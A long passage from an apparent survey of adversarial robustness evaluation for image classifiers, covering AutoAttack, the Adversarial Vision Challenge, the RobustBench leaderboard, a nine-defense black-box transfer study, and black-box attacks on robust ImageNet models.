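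Even comparison tables within a single paper mix test conditions. Zhang and colleagues copied the results for five rival CIFAR-10 defenses from Athalye and colleagues, who had tailored their attacks to the defenses and tested one of the five at about half the budget. Zhang and colleagues tested their own defense, TRADES, with standard attacks. Readers therefore could not tell from the table whether its overall conclusion was right. Later testing supported it, as AutoAttack lowered the TRADES figure by only 3.5 points.

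Two attacks with the same name may also differ in strength. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, which leads to bugs or an unnoticed loss of strength. They add that researchers do not consistently enforce limits on an attack's computation.

Many papers test defenses under similar conditions, using CIFAR-10, a budget of about 8/255, a wide ResNet and some version of PGD. But their results are overstated by different amounts, which can change how the defenses rank. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported 58% robust accuracy for a model in a 2020 paper on overfitting, while Croce and colleagues reported 53.42% for it under AutoAttack. TRADES fell from 56.61% to 53.08% under the same attack. The Rice model's lead over TRADES therefore shrinks from 1.4 points on the teams' own figures to 0.3 under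 AutoAttack.

### Why authors overrate their own defenses

A defense can show high accuracy because it is strong or because the attack is weak, and an author who sees a high figure has little reason to keep looking for a fault. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) complain in *Guessing Smart* that researchers very often test attacks on weak defenses and defenses with weak attacks, and that they cherry-pick the results.

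The broadest evidence comes from the study by Croce and Hein described earlier, in which AutoAttack lowered almost every accuracy figure they took from 35 papers. Even teams that tried to follow the published guidelines for testing defenses sometimes made mistakes. Croce and Hein attribute these mistakes to the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each new defense.

A comparison of PGD variants on 43 models shows how easily an honest test can overstate robustness. Under the best ordinary version of PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, the models' average accuracy was 54.84%. Replacing only the loss with DLR, which ignores the scale of the scores, lowered the average to 50.47%, and also setting the step size automatically lowered it to 48.53%. An author who ran PGD with the standard loss would therefore have overstated robustness by about six points on average.

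Some published defenses had almost no robustness. Four models near the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table have clean accuracy between 89% and 94% but at most 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two of them come from papers at leading conferences, ICCV and ICLR. The problem was milder under the l2 budget. Croce and colleagues found no large overstatement of robustness among 13 CIFAR-10 models trained for that budget, and none dropped to zero robust accuracy.

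Researchers writing in 2019 could not have run AutoAttack, which came out in 2020, and they may have used the best tools they had. This is a fair objection to judging some of their papers by the newer attack, but it doesn't excuse the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke using only techniques that were already known.

The objection has merit for recent work. For 12 of the 98 defended models in the CIFAR-10 table, the original paper's test gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack did, by up to 0.37 points. Eleven of these come from papers by Gowal's and Rebuffi's teams, who added another attack to AutoAttack. Authors who train large networks adversarially now tend to test them properly. The premise holds best for older papers and, as later examples show, for defenses with an unusual component.

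### What a shared test has to get right

Testing every defense against the same attacker makes the robustness figures comparable, more or less by definition, but their accuracy depends on how strong the attacker is. Croce and colleagues list earlier shared tests that fell short. The benchmark by Dong and colleagues covered only five defenses on CIFAR-10, and in a few cases it reported higher robustness than the original papers. A leaderboard built on RayS, a label-only attack, also tends to give higher figures than the original papers.

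The harder objection is that a common test seems inherently unfair. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. If they are right, a test with a fixed attacker favors whichever defenses happen to block that particular attacker.

Test organizers can respond by letting the attackers change as the defenses change, or by keeping the attack fixed and admitting only defenses on which it works well. The Adversarial Vision Challenge took the first approach, and RobustBench mostly takes the second.

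### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes the design of a competition at the NeurIPS 2018 conference. Teams could enter a defended model, an untargeted attack or a targeted attack. The organizers ran the entries against each other, so each defense faced attackers trying to beat it. In a similar competition the year before, attackers could not query the models. Brendel and colleagues thought this made defense much too easy, since a model had to resist only attacks that were not aimed at it.

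Entrants trained their models on Tiny ImageNet. The organizers collected new test images, gave 500 to the entrants for development and kept 4,500 secret. During an attack, the model returned only its predicted label, and the attack could send at most 1,000 queries per image. Because attackers never saw gradients or scores, hiding them gave a defense no advantage.

Several rules kept models from winning by tricks:

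- A model had to be stateless, handling each image without any memory of earlier ones. Otherwise it could store the original image and recognize altered copies of it.
- It had to be deterministic, so that the same image always got the same label.
- It had to classify an image within 40 milliseconds on a particular graphics processor.
- If it returned an error for a legitimate image, the error counted as a successful attack.

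Each attack had 900 seconds for a batch of ten images. If it failed to produce an adversarial image, the organizers recorded a plain grey image instead, which is usually far from the original.

For each test image s, the organizers took the smallest change that any of the five best attacks had found:

d(s) = the smallest l2 distance between s and an adversarial image from any of the five attacks

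model score = the median of d(s) over all test images

Models were scored by applying the per-image rule from the first section to distances, and a higher score was better. An attack's score was the median distance it needed over all test images and the five best models, so a lower score was better.

A median score of 3 means that attackers can fool the model on half of the images with l2 changes of at most 3. The challenge measured the size of change needed to bring accuracy under attack down to 50%, whereas most tests measure accuracy at a fixed size of change.

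Clean accuracy strongly affects the score under this rule, because an image that the model gets wrong without any attack has a distance of zero, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track* (2018). If the clean accuracy is c, a share 1 − c of the images has a distance of zero, so the overall median is the distance below which (c − 0.5)/c of the correctly classified images fall. With c = 0.6, this share is about 17%, so the score depends on how the model does on fairly fragile images. With c = 0.9, it is 44%, close to the median of the correctly classified images. A model with a clean accuracy below 50% scores zero, however robust it is on the images it classifies correctly.

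Every two weeks, the organizers updated the list of the five best models and attacks and tested all entries against the new opponents. To save computing time, they first ran every model against every attack on ten images, kept the better half of each, and repeated this with more images until ten models and ten attacks were left. The final round used 500 images that had not been used before, and only teams that published their code could take part.

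More than 60 teams competed. The winning model, a TRADES entry by Zhang and colleagues, had a mean l2 distance 11.41% above the runner-up's. The official score was a median, so 11.41% isn't its winning margin, and a few images with very large distances could have raised the mean. The team also expanded the original 100,000 training images to 550,000 through augmentation, so it is hard to say how much of the lead came from the TRADES loss.

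Brunner and colleagues, who took second place in the targeted track, reported that the plain Boundary Attack reached a median distance of 20.2 against the top five models with 1,000 queries. Smoother noise patterns and gradients from surrogate models strengthened the attack, reducing the distance to 9.5. In the untargeted track, they entered a dummy attack that only guessed at random using smooth noise, and it still finished in the top ten.

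That suggests the attackers were weak overall, although the top five, who set the scores, were better. Most of the winning attacks were transfer attacks computed on large groups of adversarially trained surrogates. The challenge therefore tested models mainly against good transfer attacks, and much less against attacks that make many queries. HopSkipJump, a more query-efficient attack, came out the following year.

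### RobustBench

RobustBench has run as a public leaderboard since 2020 and has no closing date. It tests models under a white-box threat model, with fixed limits on how much the attacker can change an image. It runs AutoAttack on each model and reports the share of test images that the model still labels correctly. For ImageNet, the maintainers use the same 5,000 randomly chosen images for every model, because testing on the full set of 50,000 would take too long.

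Anyone can propose a model if they have a public paper and share the trained parameters. The maintainers then run the test themselves, so a defense is attacked by someone other than the team that built it. This directly addresses the problem of authors testing their own defenses too weakly. The maintainers can temporarily list a model without its parameters, but they mark the result as unverified.

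The test is also repeatable. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on a CIFAR-10 model, and the model's score of 62.82% varied by about 0.02 points. One run took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor.

To keep AutoAttack reliable, the rules exclude three kinds of model:

- **Models whose gradient is generally zero**, for example because they round the input. White-box attacks then fail, attacks without gradients are usually weaker, and BPDA needs a different approximation for each defense.
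- **Models that use randomness.** Averaging over many runs often works but not always. The label for one image can also change from run to run, so robust accuracy would need a different definition.
- **Models that solve an optimization problem for each image.** Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the generated picture that best matches the input. Computing a gradient through such a search is very expensive or hardly possible.

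Croce and colleagues concede that these rules could bias the field and discourage some research. They argue that reliable results matter more than accepting every defense, and that most of the excluded defenses make attacks harder without adding much robustness. They promised to relax the rules once somebody finds a standard way to test the excluded models. The project's documentation still listed the same three rules in May 2026.

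Designers could still learn to beat AutoAttack in particular, so the maintainers invite outsiders to attack the listed models in any way they like. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached, and it sorts models by the lower figure. For instance, it ranks the k-winners-take-all model by its accuracy after repeated runs of Square Attack, which is lower than its accuracy under AutoAttack.

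These outside attacks have corrected some important results. MeanSparse seemed to improve already robust networks with little extra computation, but a BPDA attack showed that they were less robust than first reported. The same was true of a defense that adds a neural ODE, a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The table gives accuracy under attack (in %) from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards.

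| Addition | Dataset | Base network alone | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Each addition seems to gain one to five points under AutoAttack, but under the strongest known attack it scores slightly below the network it was meant to improve. The evaluators attacked the neural ODE simply by computing adversarial examples on the base network and transferring them. These figures give no evidence that the additions help, but they don't prove that the additions do harm, because the base networks' scores are upper bounds too.

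AutoAttack's automatic warning detected only part of this. The leaderboard marks the neural ODE's AutoAttack score as potentially unreliable, but none of the three MeanSparse scores. Without the BPDA results, MeanSparse would rank first on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The common test, AutoAttack, seems to be very accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks. A newer attack, MALT, lowered the scores of two such models on CIFAR-100 by only 0.01 and 0.06 points. But AutoAttack can be off by several points when a defense adds something that interferes with the gradient.

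### What each design gains and gives up

| | Adversarial Vision Challenge | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | labels, 1,000 queries per image | parameters and gradients |
| Attacks | the five best entries, chosen again every two weeks | AutoAttack, plus any outside evaluation |
| Budget | none; the score is a distance | fixed |
| Score | median smallest l2 change | share of images still correct |
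| Excluded models | random, stateful or slow | random, zero-gradient or optimizing at test time |
| Test images | new and secret | public |
| Duration | one season | no closing date |

The challenge's main strength was that attackers could respond to the defenses. If a model made one attack fail, attackers would soon try another. Teams could not train against the final test because they did not know which images or attacks it would use. The attackers also had about as much access to the models as a real outsider would.

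A model's score in the challenge depended on which attacks other teams entered, so a score from 2018 can't be clearly compared with one from any later test. Croce and colleagues make a related point, that a competition with a deadline can only find the best defenses of its time. The challenge was also expensive to run. Amazon contributed cloud computing worth $65,000, while RobustBench runs on its maintainers' own machines, and they put the cost of storing its models at two dollars a month.

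RobustBench runs the same main test, AutoAttack, on every model, without an opponent motivated to break each one. Readers can therefore compare a model from 2024 with one from 2018 and follow progress over the years. But anyone can study the test in advance, and a score is corrected only if somebody writes a better attack. Croce and colleagues saw this weakness in an older project, RobustML, which relied entirely on outside evaluations and did not get enough of them. Their own leaderboard, RobustBench, depends less on volunteers because every model has at least faced AutoAttack. Still, stronger attacks from outside their team have lowered the scores of only four of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models. The other scores may be right, or few people may have tried to lower them.

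Neither design equalizes the networks or the training data, but RobustBench lists both, so a reader can compare models of similar size. Its table is a fine way to rank trained models but a weaker way to rank defense methods, because a method can move up by using a bigger network. A shared environment therefore removes the differences between papers in testing, but only some of the differences in training.

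### RobustBench today

The RobustBench leaderboard is still online but has grown little recently. In April 2026, its main CIFAR-10 table had 99 rows, including one undefended model. Ten rows came from 2024 papers and none from later ones. The highest accuracy was 73.71%, for the best network by Bartoldson and colleagues. About a third of the rows list the reliability warning as "Unknown", mostly because those models entered the table before the warning existed.

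The best CIFAR-100 model scores 42.66% and the best ImageNet model 59.68%. The runner-up on ImageNet scores 59.56%, a difference of six images out of 5,000. Croce and colleagues found that changing software library versions could shift clean accuracy on those images by up to 0.16 points, so this lead means very little.

The software's latest packaged release was on 11 April 2025, according to PyPI (2025), the public index of Python packages. The most recent news item in the project's documentation is from May 2022. The leaderboard remains a good record of adversarial training up to 2024, but readers can't judge a defense from 2025 or 2026 by its absence.

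### Whether the score is the right one for choosing a defense

Suppose that a leaderboard measures robust accuracy perfectly. Someone who has to choose a classifier may still want to know something else.

A good score is necessary for security but not sufficient, because real attackers need not stay within the test's budget. Croce and colleagues consider small pixel changes realistic where an attacker can submit a digital image directly, but attacks in the physical world look very different. The score is therefore more useful for ruling out bad defenses than for choosing between two good ones.

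The order of the leaderboard also assumes that every image comes from an attacker. In practice, most images may be harmless, and then clean accuracy matters more. If an attacker controls a share p of the images, the expected accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack

The top CIFAR-10 model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack. MixedNUTS, in sixth place, has 95.19% and 69.71%. The two models have equal overall accuracy when p, the share of inputs that attackers control, is 1.51/(1.51 + 4.00), or about 27%. Below that share, MixedNUTS is the better choice, provided that all errors are equally serious. The undefended model, with 94.78% and 0%, beats the top model only if p is below about 1.5%. The leaderboard therefore shows more clearly whether to defend a model than which of the leading defenses to use.

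Properties other than robustness can matter too. Croce and colleagues found that the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was about 4% for an undefended model and averaged 21% for robust ones, which were mostly underconfident. Rescaling the confidence scores removed much of the difference. Robust models can also do worse on ordinary disturbances. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, the undefended model classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of disturbance, however.

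The common test is still useful despite these limits. Because its conditions are fixed, users can weight the figures themselves, and they can download most of the models to measure whatever else they need. There is also some evidence that the scores carry over to other images. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on three related collections of photographs.

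A more serious gap is that RobustBench tests defenses against attackers who have the model's parameters. An operator who keeps the parameters secret may face much weaker black-box attackers. The white-box ranking is a good guide for that operator only if the same defenses also rank highest against query and transfer attacks.

Many of the defenses built against such attackers have no score, because both designs exclude models that add fresh random noise to each query and diffusion purifiers that rely on random noise. The challenge's ban on memory also ruled out detectors that look for suspicious series of queries. An operator who wants to compare these defenses with adversarial training needs a common test that admits them and gives the attacker only black-box access.

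## Nine defenses tested under one black-box attacker

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defenses published since 2018 against the same black-box attacker. Some of the defenses use randomness, and some refuse to answer suspicious queries. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken four of the nine with white-box attacks, and Mahmood and colleagues wanted to know whether such defenses could still protect a model whose parameters stay secret.

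### The nine defenses

Three of the defenses combine several networks:

- Ensemble Diversity (ADP) trains three networks together and averages their outputs. A penalty during training pushes their scores for the wrong classes apart, so that a change that fools one network is less likely to fool the others.
- Error-correcting output codes (ECOC) assign each class a codeword, and a group of four networks predicts its bits. The codewords differ in many places, so an attacker has to alter many outputs at once to turn one class into another.
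- Buffer Zones (BUZz) gives each network its own fixed, secret transformation of the image. It returns a label only if all the networks agree, and otherwise rejects the image. BUZz-2 has two networks and BUZz-8 has eight.

Four defenses alter the image before classifying it:

- Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) picks several transformations at random for every query, such as swirling, zooming, adding noise or changing the colours, and applies them in random order. The network trains on images altered in this way. The number in a name such as BaRT-4 gives the number of transformations.
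- The Distribution Classifier (DistC) randomly resizes and pads many copies of the image and collects the network's probabilities for each copy. A second, small network then chooses a label from the spread of those probabilities.
- ComDefend uses one network to compress each pixel from 24 bits to 12, adds noise to the compressed version and uses another network to reconstruct the image. The classifier itself stays the same.
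- Feature Distillation (FD) is a modified form of JPEG compression. It rounds coarsely at the spatial frequencies that matter little to the classifier and finely at those that matter a lot.

The last two defenses are The Odds are Odd (Odds), which rejects an image if added noise shifts its class scores suspiciously, and k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which masks gradients by changing the activation function.

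### The attacker

The test used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The undefended models were a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10, with 92.78% clean accuracy, and a VGG-16 for Fashion-MNIST, with 93.56%. Mahmood and colleagues built almost every defense on the same two networks. ECOC was an exception because its networks predict single bits and need to be much smaller.

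The attacker computed every adversarial image on a surrogate, a small network with four convolutional layers. The non-adaptive attacker trained the surrogate on the original labels. The adaptive attacker trained it on the defended model's labels and had 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images.

The adaptive attacker also created new images. After training the surrogate on the labelled images, the attacker copied each one, shifted every pixel of the copy by 0.1 in a direction given by the surrogate's gradient, and used the defended model to label the result. Each repetition doubled the number of images. The attacker started with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the surrogate trained on 400,000 in the fourth and last round. At the Clarifai price mentioned earlier, that many labels would have cost about $960.

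Six white-box methods then generated adversarial examples on the surrogate. FGSM takes one large gradient step, BIM takes many small ones, PGD does the same from a random starting point, and MIM adds momentum. C&W and EAD search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Each method ran in targeted and untargeted versions, making twelve attacks. Mahmood and colleagues report a maximum l-infinity perturbation of 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, or about 13/255 and 26/255.

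C&W and EAD barely transferred. With all the CIFAR-10 training data, their untargeted versions fooled the undefended network on fewer than 2% of images, so they were of little use for testing any defense. Untargeted MIM was the most effective attack, and the results below are for MIM in that form unless stated otherwise.

### The accuracy-improvement metric

To score a defense, Mahmood and colleagues subtracted the accuracy of the undefended network under an attack from the accuracy of the defended model under the same kind of attack:

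gain = accuracy of the defended model − accuracy of the undefended network

When the attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training data, the undefended network kept 25.9% accuracy and Odds kept 57.8%, a gain of 31.9 points. Rejecting an adversarial image counted as a correct response.

The adaptive tests seem to have used only images the model under test had labelled correctly before the attack. Otherwise the undefended network could not have scored 98.6% under C&W, since its clean accuracy is 92.78%. The scores are therefore 100% minus the attack success rate, and the gain doesn't account for any clean accuracy the defense loses. Mahmood and colleagues report that loss separately.

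### Seven of nine gained little

The table shows the gains against an adaptive attacker who has all the training data, and the changes in clean accuracy, both in percentage points. For BaRT, it shows the version that gained most on each dataset (BaRT-4 on CIFAR-10 and BaRT-6 on Fashion-MNIST).

| Defense | CIFAR-10 gain | Clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST gain | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
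| BUZz-8 | +66.7 | −17.1 | +80.9 | −15.8 |
| BUZz-2 | +49.3 | −7.7 | +62.0 | −8.2 |
| Odds | +31.9 | −21.4 | +2.4 | −18.1 |
| BaRT | +18.4 | −17.7 | +30.6 | −15.4 |
| Feature Distillation | +13.8 | −21.5 | −4.3 | −8.2 |
| ComDefend | +8.4 | −4.3 | +7.4 | −0.5 |
| DistC | −1.0 | −9.6 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| ECOC | −3.0 | −3.7 | +7.4 | −1.4 |
| ADP | −11.2 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| k-WTA | −12.4 | −5.3 | −4.8 | −0.5 |

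Mahmood and colleagues call a gain below 25 points marginal. By that standard, seven of the nine defenses offered only marginal protection on each dataset. The exceptions were BUZz and Odds on CIFAR-10, and BUZz and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST. All three of these defenses lowered clean accuracy considerably.

Some of the failures have fairly simple explanations. k-WTA's gradient masking does not hinder this attack because the surrogate learns from labels and never uses the defended model's gradient. Mahmood and colleagues reason that a new activation function should not add security if the network still processes ordinary images in almost the same way. DistC retrains only the last step of classification and leaves the convolutional layers nearly unchanged, so it is vulnerable to much the same image perturbations as the undefended network.

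ADP and k-WTA did worse than no defense on CIFAR-10, which is harder to explain. Mahmood and colleagues have no explanation for ADP. They attribute k-WTA's result to its lower clean accuracy, which they trace to a different software library. Lower clean accuracy seems insufficient to explain the result, since the test apparently left out images that the model had already misclassified, and k-WTA's deficit relative to no defense reached 25.8 points when the attacker had a quarter of the data.

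### How the attacker's data changes the result

The next table gives the accuracies themselves (in %) on CIFAR-10, for attackers with different shares of the training data.

| Training data | Undefended | BUZz-8 | Odds | BaRT-10 | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3 | 99.3 | 89.7 | 46.8 | 77.5 |
| 25% | 59.7 | 97.1 | 75.8 | 38.9 | 33.9 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 94.7 | 61.1 | 41.8 | 18.5 |
| 75% | 39.2 | 94.2 | 58.8 | 39.1 | 14.9 |
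| 100% | 25.9 | 92.6 | 57.8 | 38.2 | 13.5 |

An attacker with 500 images, 1% of the training set, fools the undefended CIFAR-10 network about a fifth of the time, and one with all 50,000 images succeeds about three quarters of the time. Keeping the training data private therefore protects this network from the attack better than most of the nine defenses do. This is much less true of Fashion-MNIST, where the undefended network's accuracy falls to 47.5% when the attacker has 1% of the data and to 13.5% when the attacker has a quarter of it.

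A defense's gain can mislead because it also depends on how accurate the undefended network is under the same attack. BUZz-8 had its highest accuracy against the weakest attacker but gained only 20 points. The undefended network already kept 79.3% accuracy, so no defense could have gained more than 20.7 points. Feature Distillation's accuracy stayed at about 40% when the attacker's share of the data went from 75% to 100%, but its gain rose from 0.7 to 13.8 points because the undefended network became easier to fool.

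The count of seven also depends on the attacker. When the attacker had 75% of the Fashion-MNIST data and used targeted MIM, ECOC gained 27.5 points, which would have put it above the cutoff.

### Why BaRT's results differ between datasets

Mahmood and colleagues attribute BaRT's uneven results to the harm its transformations do to clean images. BaRT-10, the strongest version for CIFAR-10, classified only about 48% of clean images correctly, a loss of 44 points. The strongest version for Fashion-MNIST was BaRT-8, because two groups of transformations need colour. It classified about 72% of clean images correctly. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that designers must choose the transformations separately for each dataset.

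The C&W results support this. C&W examples fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network only 1.4% of the time, but BaRT-10 got 42% of its C&W examples wrong. Most of those errors must come from the random transformations rather than the attack. This also explains why BaRT-10's accuracy in the table above barely changes as the attacker gets more data.

But the difference between the datasets is also due in large part to the baseline. Against the attacker with all the data, BaRT-4 kept 44.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% on Fashion-MNIST. Its gain over the undefended network was still larger on Fashion-MNIST (27.3 points compared with 18.4), because the undefended network there kept only 11.1% accuracy under a budget twice as large.

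### How rejection starves the surrogate

BUZz and Odds can both reject a queried image instead of labeling it, which interferes with the adaptive attack. An adversarial image has to cross the whole region of rejected images to reach a wrong class, which usually takes a larger change than crossing a boundary directly between two classes. The attacker also gets fewer labels for training the surrogate.

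If the attacker sends BUZz-8 a slightly altered photograph of a cat, and seven networks classify it as a cat but one classifies it as a dog, BUZz-8 rejects it. The surrogate has ten classes and none for "rejected", so the attacker discards the image. The artificial images are especially likely to be discarded, because the attacker changes their pixel values by 0.1, twice the CIFAR-10 budget. Those images would also have been the most useful for training the surrogate on where the defended model changes its answer.

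On Fashion-MNIST, access to the defended model's labels raised the attack's success rate against the undefended network from 64.9% to 88.9%. Against BUZz-8, this adaptive attack did slightly worse than the non-adaptive one, succeeding on 8.0% of images instead of 9.7%. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the missing labels may be the reason. On CIFAR-10, the success rate against BUZz-8 also fell, from 10.8% for the non-adaptive attack to 7.4% for the adaptive one. An attacker who can query the model can also choose not to, so the non-adaptive result is the better estimate of BUZz-8's weakness.

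An attacker can also learn from a rejection, since it suggests that the image lies near the edge of a class. The attacker could give the surrogate an eleventh class for rejected images, then look for changes that lead to a wrong class other than the eleventh. Mahmood and colleagues considered this but decided against it, because they would have had to rewrite the goal of every untargeted attack. They leave open whether it would work better. BUZz-8's high score may therefore be partly due to the attacker not using much of the information the defense reveals.

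### Four choices that shape the ranking

Mahmood and colleagues left out adversarial training because they wanted to measure what each defense contributes by itself. Almost any of the nine could be combined with adversarial training, but then nobody could tell which part provided the security. That is a good reason not to combine them, but it doesn't explain why adversarial training wasn't tested separately as a tenth defense. The ranking therefore lacks the defense with the best record in other tests.

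Mahmood and colleagues left out query attacks because they preferred an attack that works on nearly every defense. They cite earlier findings that masked scores can defeat score-based attacks, that label-only attacks may do poorly against random models, and that a little input noise may be enough to stop query attacks. However, only four of the nine defenses (BaRT, DistC, ComDefend and Odds) add randomness when they classify an image, so the argument about randomness doesn't apply to the other five. Square Attack did very well against one of those five, k-WTA. Qin and colleagues later showed that attackers can also partly overcome noise by taking larger steps or averaging replies.

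The omission matters most for BUZz, the apparent winner. Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) introduced BUZz in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*. They also skipped label-only attacks, arguing that these need too many queries. They suspected that BUZz would resist attackers who can see scores as well, but did not check. An attack such as HopSkipJump could treat a rejection like any other failed step, but how close it would get to the original image is unknown.

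The study counts a rejected image as a successful defense, because an attack has to produce a wrong label to succeed. This makes sense if a person reviews rejected images, but less sense if the attacker only wants to stop the classifier from recognising something, since a rejection achieves that as well as an error does. BUZz-8's 92.6% on CIFAR-10 combines images it still labelled correctly with images it refused to label.

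The gain also rewards caution too generously. A defense that rejected nearly every image would be almost impossible to fool and would get close to the maximum gain, although nobody could use it. The 2019 paper by Mahmood and colleagues had a measure that avoids this. If p is the clean accuracy of the undefended network, γ the clean accuracy that the defense gives up and α the attack success rate, then

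δ = p − (p − γ) × (1 − α)

is the total drop in accuracy from an undefended network without an attacker to a defended one with an attacker. The product (p − γ) × (1 − α) is the accuracy under attack from the first section, except that rejected adversarial images count as correct. Applying it to the nine-defense results gives these figures (in %), with the gains in points:

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Not fooled, of those first correct | Not fooled, of all images | Gain in the study | Gain over all images |
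|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 92.8 | 25.9 | 24.0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, BUZz-8 | 75.7 | 92.6 | 70.1 | 66.7 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10, Odds | 71.4 | 57.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 | 17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, undefended | 93.6 | 11.1 | 10.4 | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, BUZz-8 | 77.8 | 92.0 | 71.6 | 80.9 | 61 |
| Fashion-MNIST, BaRT-6 | 78.2 | 41.7 | 32.6 | 30.6 | 22 |

Counting the lost clean accuracy puts both Odds and BaRT below 25 points. BUZz is then the only defense that reaches that threshold on either dataset, so eight of the nine are marginal instead of seven. Mahmood and colleagues preferred the simpler gain because they wanted to compare each defense with no defense. But δ also allows that comparison, since one can calculate it for the undefended network.

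Mahmood and colleagues justify the 25-point threshold with an example. If the undefended network is about 40% accurate under attack, a defense should add at least 25 points so that the attack fails more than half the time. But just over 10 points would be enough for that. On Fashion-MNIST, where the undefended network's accuracy under attack is 11.1%, a gain of 25 points would still let the attack succeed on almost two thirds of images. The threshold is a judgement about what counts as useful, and a defense just above it may not be much better than one just below.

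BUZz had another advantage because three of the study's four authors had also designed it, and they took the attack's settings from the BUZz paper. They disclose that they chose BUZz because it was built for this kind of attacker. It was also the only one of the nine defenses whose designers had tested it against a similar attacker. The result agrees with their earlier finding of attack success rates as low as 7% on CIFAR-10, but doesn't independently confirm it.

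### What other work found about these defenses

Tramèr and colleagues had broken Odds completely because they knew how its detector worked. In the nine-defense study, an attacker who knew only the labels succeeded on 42% of CIFAR-10 images, so keeping the method secret protected that model somewhat. Secrecy hardly helped on Fashion-MNIST, where the attack succeeded 86.5% of the time. This may be partly because Mahmood and colleagues set the detector's thresholds using adversarial examples with a budget of 0.015, less than a sixth of the attacker's budget. But the gap between the two budgets was even larger on CIFAR-10, so it can't be the whole explanation.

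*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) describes BaRT as one of the few defenses that still show some robustness against attacks tailored to them, and cites an accuracy of 29% on CIFAR-10 under a customised white-box attack. But *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that the BPDA attack in BaRT's original evaluation was ineffective, so that evaluation probably overstated BaRT's robustness.

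Sitawarin and colleagues then built a stronger attack and tried it on their own random-transformation defense, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attack reduced accuracy by 83%, compared with 19% for the usual method of averaging gradients over random runs. Training the defense on examples from the new attack made it much more robust. The nine-defense study had not included this kind of training, known as adversarial training.

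### How much robustness the study demonstrates

The negative results are the most reliable. ADP, ECOC, DistC and k-WTA gave a CIFAR-10 model no protection against a fairly simple attack with one small surrogate. Each accuracy is an upper bound, so a stronger attack could only lower these defenses' scores. A defense's gain over the undefended network is not a bound in either direction, because a stronger attack would lower the undefended network's score too.

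BUZz's positive result is much less certain. The undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 25.9% accuracy in this test, while AutoAttack reduces such a network to 0% at the smaller budget of 8/255. The surrogate attack therefore missed adversarial examples for about a quarter of the images even without a defense, and it may have missed many more on BUZz. The newer transfer methods described earlier, or several larger surrogates, would make the test harder.

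If we accept the figures, BUZz-8 safely handles about 70% of all CIFAR-10 test images at 13/255, counting those it rejects, and has a clean accuracy of 75.7%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 64.2% correctly at 8/255 when the attacker's surrogate was a separately trained copy of it, and its clean accuracy was 87.3%. That network never rejects an image, but it faced a smaller perturbation budget and a different surrogate, so the two results don't show which defense is better.

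## How the strongest current models fare against black-box attacks

The nine-defense study left out adversarial training, although networks trained this way lead the white-box rankings. Djilani and colleagues tested such networks in RobustBlack, first posted in December 2024. They attacked nine robust ImageNet models from RobustBench to find out whether models that resist AutoAttack also resist attackers who can't see the parameters. Most of the black-box attacks did very badly against these models, though the result depends heavily on the attacker's choice of surrogate.

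### The models and the attacks

The test used 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255, the same as RobustBench. The nine models differ in how their designers made them robust:

- Three ResNets of different sizes from Hadi Salman's team had ordinary adversarial training.
- A small vision transformer (ViT-S) from Naman Singh's team also had adversarial training, and its first layers are convolutional.
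- Four larger networks from Chang Liu's team combined adversarial training with pretraining, weight averaging and heavy data augmentation. Two are ConvNeXts, a modern convolutional design, and two are Swin transformers. Each comes in a base size (B) and a large size (L).
- One model by Bai and colleagues is a MixedNUTS model, which combines a robust Swin-L with a standard ConvNeXtV2-L.

Ten of the attacks were pure transfer attacks, most of which took ten gradient steps on an ordinary surrogate. Of the two hybrid attacks, BASES adjusted the weights of ten surrogates over 20 rounds, and TREMBA used about 4,000 queries per image. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, and SignFlip, which uses only its labels, needed no surrogate and were each allowed 1,000 queries per image. The success rates count only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

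### Results at the standard budget

Square Attack succeeded on 79.04% of images against an undefended ResNet-50, about 16% against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and about 8.7% against Swin-L, the top model on RobustBench at the time. AutoAttack, which is mostly white-box, succeeded on about 26% of images against the same Swin-L.

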